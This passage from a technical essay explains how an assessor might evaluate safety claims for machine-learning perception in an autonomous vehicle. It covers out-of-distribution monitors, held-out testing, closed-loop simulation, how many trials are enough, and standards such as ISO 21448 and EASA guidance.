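4. The controller and the fallback keep the vehicle safe despite those misses and errors.
5. Data from the road will reveal where the other claims are wrong, and the builder will act on them.

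### Checking the claims

Support for the first claim should start with why the network might fail on strange objects, which a bare list of them doesn't explain. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three causes of failure, using a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the images do cover, because the builder chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The remedies are, respectively, to keep the vehicle out of China, to collect more images, and to change the model.

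Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2025) also cover deliberate attacks, such as black lines painted on a road to imitate a lane marking. They expect these attacks to fool general-purpose monitors, so the builder needs separate defences and tests for them. They use "semantic shift" for a known kind of object in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck, and "novelty" for a kind of object that fits none of the system's categories. An assessor who reads "tested under semantic shift" has to ask whether the builder tested known objects in unusual states or new kinds of object.

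The second claim needs a testable requirement. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false positive rate at a given true positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". These rates should be based on the vehicle's hazards. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot with a laser. The objective of not hitting a person becomes a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the measured distance to any obstacle. This rule would be too cautious for a car, which would stop for every moving vehicle the laser detected. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the hazard analysis to find situations where a perception error is dangerous, and designing monitors for those. The example vehicle could then have a lenient requirement at 5 m/s, where overestimating the distance by 60% does no harm, and a strict one at 18 m/s.

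The assessor can't check the second and third claims separately. Suppose the builder tests 100 kinds of unfamiliar object. The monitor misses 10 of them, and the distance error exceeds the vehicle's 4 m margin for 20. If the two failures were unrelated, about two objects would cause both. But a grey mattress that the network mistakes for road may well cause both, and as many as 10 objects could do so. The builder therefore has to report the distance errors for the objects the monitor missed.

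For the fifth claim, Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to cover both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as crops growing around a farm robot. If a change lasts, the builder has to go back to the specification and update the ODD and the safety case, as well as retrain the network.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that the correct answer is often unavailable while the system runs, so the builder has to record sensor data and label them later. Vehicles can't store everything, so the builder needs to keep the images that the monitor flagged and a random sample of the others, because the flagged images alone can't show what the monitor missed. An assessor should also ask for tests of each correction, because robotaxis entered closed lanes again after a software update meant to prevent this.

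### Holding out whole kinds of condition

A common way to test a network is to set aside a random fifth of the recorded images and train on the rest. If the camera records 10 images a second, this tests very little. In the middle of a recording, a test image has one neighbour taken 0.1 s earlier and another 0.1 s later, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the network has trained on an almost identical image.

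Setting aside whole drives for testing is better, but if caravans appear in the training drives, the test still doesn't measure how the system handles an object it has never seen. To measure that, the builder has to remove every caravan from training, calibration and threshold setting, and then test on caravans. The same applies to fog, night driving or a new city. To use the data fully, the builder can repeat this for each object or condition in turn and report the worst result beside the average.

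Developers have to reserve some kinds of unfamiliar conditions for the final test. Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector can perform well on the unfamiliar data its developers had and poorly on new kinds. Developers might therefore use trucks and fog to choose the detector and set its threshold, and keep caravans and snow for the final test.

Tuning on the final test can make a mediocre monitor look perfect. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar objects, and the final test contains 30 of them. The chance that it catches all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the builder tries 20 equally mediocre settings, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 30 is 58%. The results for different settings are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but the builder would still report the luckiest setting. The same problem arises if the builder repairs the system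 after a failed test and tests it again on the same caravans, so the repaired system needs to be tested on a new kind of object.

Pretrained networks make it harder to keep test objects out of the training data. Hodge and colleagues note that a foundation model may have encountered the "unfamiliar" test objects in its huge training set. If it has, the test is misleading, as it was for the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The builder should document what the pretraining data contained, as far as the supplier discloses it, and include test objects that are unlikely to be in it, such as purpose-built shapes.

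The training labels also need checking. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment with 20 OOD detection methods in which incorrect labels clearly worsened detection. Many of the methods could not tell familiar images that the classifier got wrong from unfamiliar ones.

### Testing the whole loop

Recorded images don't show the results of the controller's actions, such as how a caravan looks from 20 m away at 18 m/s when the vehicle reacts late. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which closed-loop simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

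Ferreira and colleagues say an evaluation should establish that the system never reaches a dangerous state, that it remains available for its task, and that the monitor runs within the system's limits on time and hardware. They describe a simple way to measure the first two, which is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. Suppose the results for the vehicle are as follows.

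| Outcome of 1,000 invented runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the trip | 900 | 780 |
| Collided | 40 | 5 |
| Got stuck | 60 | 215 |

Ferreira and colleagues also describe three metrics that Guérin and others proposed: Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Loss. If we only count runs, the safety gain is the 35 collisions the monitor prevents, the residual hazard is the five that remain, and the availability loss is 120 trips. AUROC can't replace these numbers, because a detector can score higher on it and still make the system less available. In the ATOM-CBF tests, the detector with the higher AUROC left the simulated car stuck in two thirds of its runs.

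The same test should measure the monitor's running time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running time and even fewer consider the worst case. A monitor that takes 60 ms on average fits easily into the 100 ms between images. But when it occasionally takes 400 ms, a vehicle moving at 18 m/s travels 7.2 m before the monitor can raise an alarm, which is more than the vehicle's whole margin.

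Simulation lets the builder stage collisions safely and repeat them exactly, but a simulated caravan may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. The builder can measure this difference by repeating some of the simulated approaches on a test track, with a soft dummy as the obstacle, and comparing the distance errors. If the errors differ, the assessor should give the simulated results less weight.

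### How many trials are enough

If the probability of a collision is p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest collision rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. The limits given for the ATOM-CBF tests come from this calculation, about 3% for 100 trials without a collision and 0.3% for 1,000.

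If a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ per hour of driving, the probability that it drives T hours without a failure is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the vehicle must therefore drive about 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, would take about 300 days to accumulate those hours.

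Even a good vehicle will probably fail this test. If its true rate is one failure per 2 million hours, half the allowed rate, the chance of 3 million hours without a failure is exp(−1.5), or 22%. After one failure, the builder can keep driving, but needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the claim, or 6.3 million after two failures. If the builder changes the software after a failure, the earlier hours were driven with different software, and they count only if the builder can show that the change made nothing worse.

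The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. Suppose the builder records 1,000 approaches without a collision, but uses only 10 kinds of unfamiliar object, 100 times each. If the outcome depends mainly on the kind of object, this amounts to about 10 independent trials. Even if the builder picked the 10 kinds at random, the results only support the conclusion that fewer than about 26% of kinds cause a collision. To bring this below 1%, the builder needs about 300 kinds without a collision. Approaching each of those once would give better evidence than approaching three of them 100 times each.

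Staged encounters can replace most of the test driving. If the vehicle meets an unfamiliar obstacle once every 1,000 hours and hits fewer than one in 1,000 of these obstacles, it has fewer than one such collision per million hours. Supporting that claim takes about 3,000 staged approaches without a collision, rather than 3 million hours on the road.

However, the encounter rate is also an estimate. If vehicles met 10 unfamiliar obstacles in 10,000 hours of recorded driving, the rate could be as high as 1.7 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, and the number of staged approaches needed rises to about 5,100. Since either estimate could be wrong, the combined result is only guaranteed to have 90% confidence. The staged objects must also represent those on the road. The assessor will find that assumption the hardest to check, because nobody has a complete list of what lies on roads.

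### What the reviews could not find

There are few accepted standards for comparing OOD detectors. Hodge and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited work on verifying OOD detection for safety-critical uses. Shared frameworks and datasets exist for images but not for other kinds of data, and results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples a test includes. Hodge and colleagues call for a metrics standard that takes the system's task into account. They note that avoiding missed detections may matter more to a safety-critical system than a high AUROC, but that too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it.

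Ferreira and colleagues also find that test data and metrics vary too much for fair comparison. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several detectors gave unsatisfactory results, although the papers that introduced them had reported good ones. When the task was to catch the model's actual errors, most detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs raised many false alarms and missed many errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore decline to recommend particular methods.

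An assessor has no recognised pass mark for a builder's AUROC, so the builder has to run simple alternatives, such as the maximum softmax probability, on the same test for comparison. The largest gap concerns the fourth claim. Ferreira and colleagues say that certification requires engineers to establish how perception errors affect the safety of the entire system, and they call this an unsolved problem.

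### What standards and regulators ask

The car industry treats perception errors separately from breakdowns. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor. If the camera and computer work as designed but place a caravan at 40 m when it is 25 m away, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. Hazardous behaviour can be caused, for example, by "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" (ISO, 2022, introduction). ISO 21448 applies to systems from driver assistance to full automation and covers insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

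In the terms of ISO 21448, the network's inability to judge the distance to a caravan is a performance insufficiency. The overturned caravan is the triggering condition that activates it, and driving on towards the caravan is the hazardous behaviour. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, so a builder who follows it can't consider only known dangers. The 2022 edition also added a clause on activities after release, and ISO gives field monitoring of incidents as an example.

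How much evidence is enough depends on the acceptance criterion and the validation target. An acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", for example one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value the builder uses to argue that the criterion is met, such as "No hazardous behaviour of the functionality during a Y hour endurance run". The definitions don't set X or Y, and ISO notes that validation targets depend on the market and the operating scenarios. If the criterion is one hazardous event per million hours, and the builder wants 95% confidence from driving alone, Y has to be about 3 million.

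A safety case should state which edition of ISO 21448 it follows. The first full edition, from 2022, replaced a preliminary specification from 2019. The second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. Two other documents are related: ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case.

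Aviation rules are at an earlier stage. Machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, introduces learning assurance, which means evidence that the data and training process produce a network that meets its requirements. The guidance also distinguishes the operational domain from the operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies the term ODD to the AI component. It finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about that component.

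In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, with suggested means of compliance and guidance material (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. The consultation ran for three months. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes plans for a further proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

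### Demanding uncertainty or judging outcomes

An assessor could require the perception system to quantify its uncertainty. Rueß and Burton (2022) defend this approach in *Safe AI*, arguing that engineers should reduce uncertainty to an acceptable level, much as they reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An emergency braking system, for instance, could attach a confidence level to each object's position, motion and identification. They favor this approach because uncertainty comes from many sources, including the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the learning algorithm, and these combine in ways that are hard to predict. Without a measure of the total, a planner can't determine how much it may rely on the perception system.

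The objection to requiring a numerical estimate of a model's uncertainty is that the available estimates may be too unreliable to act on. Ferreira and colleagues agree that, in theory, a good monitor needs only a clear understanding of the model's uncertainty. But they consider provably accurate methods too slow for real-time use, and the approximations either still too slow or too unreliable. Hodge and colleagues likewise consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, though suitable for verification and for systems with low safety requirements.

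The alternative is to judge only what the vehicle does. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, and point out that a system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely. In one simulation, ATOM-CBF's distance range did not contain the true distance in almost 80% of time steps, yet the car never collided. The system would have passed a test based on outcomes despite failing one based on how often the range was correct.

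Outcomes alone are weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. Suppose the vehicle completes 3,000 staged approaches without a collision, but in 60 of them the true distance was outside the stated bound, and 50 of those 60 were at night. Counting only collisions would miss the problem. The bound failures show that the vehicle is relying on its spare margin at night, so the next collision is likely to happen then. They are also frequent enough that the builder can find out within days whether a new version of the network has fewer of them.

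How much evidence an assessor should ask for depends on what the safety case relies on. If the controller sets its speed from an error bound, the builder has to show that the bound holds for kinds of objects held out of training and calibration. If the vehicle uses radar and a laser scanner to confirm that the road is clear, whatever the camera network reports, the assessor should focus less on the camera's uncertainty and more on failures that the sensors share. In either case, an error bound that holds reliably can't make up for collisions in the closed-loop tests.

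The assessor can restrict the vehicle's use instead of rejecting it if the evidence falls short. Hodge and colleagues report that when safety engineers find poorly covered conditions, they currently either refine the requirements or narrow the ODD. For the example vehicle, the assessor could exclude night driving until the bound holds at night, or approve the vehicle for 5 m/s, a speed from which it stops within 4.6 m.
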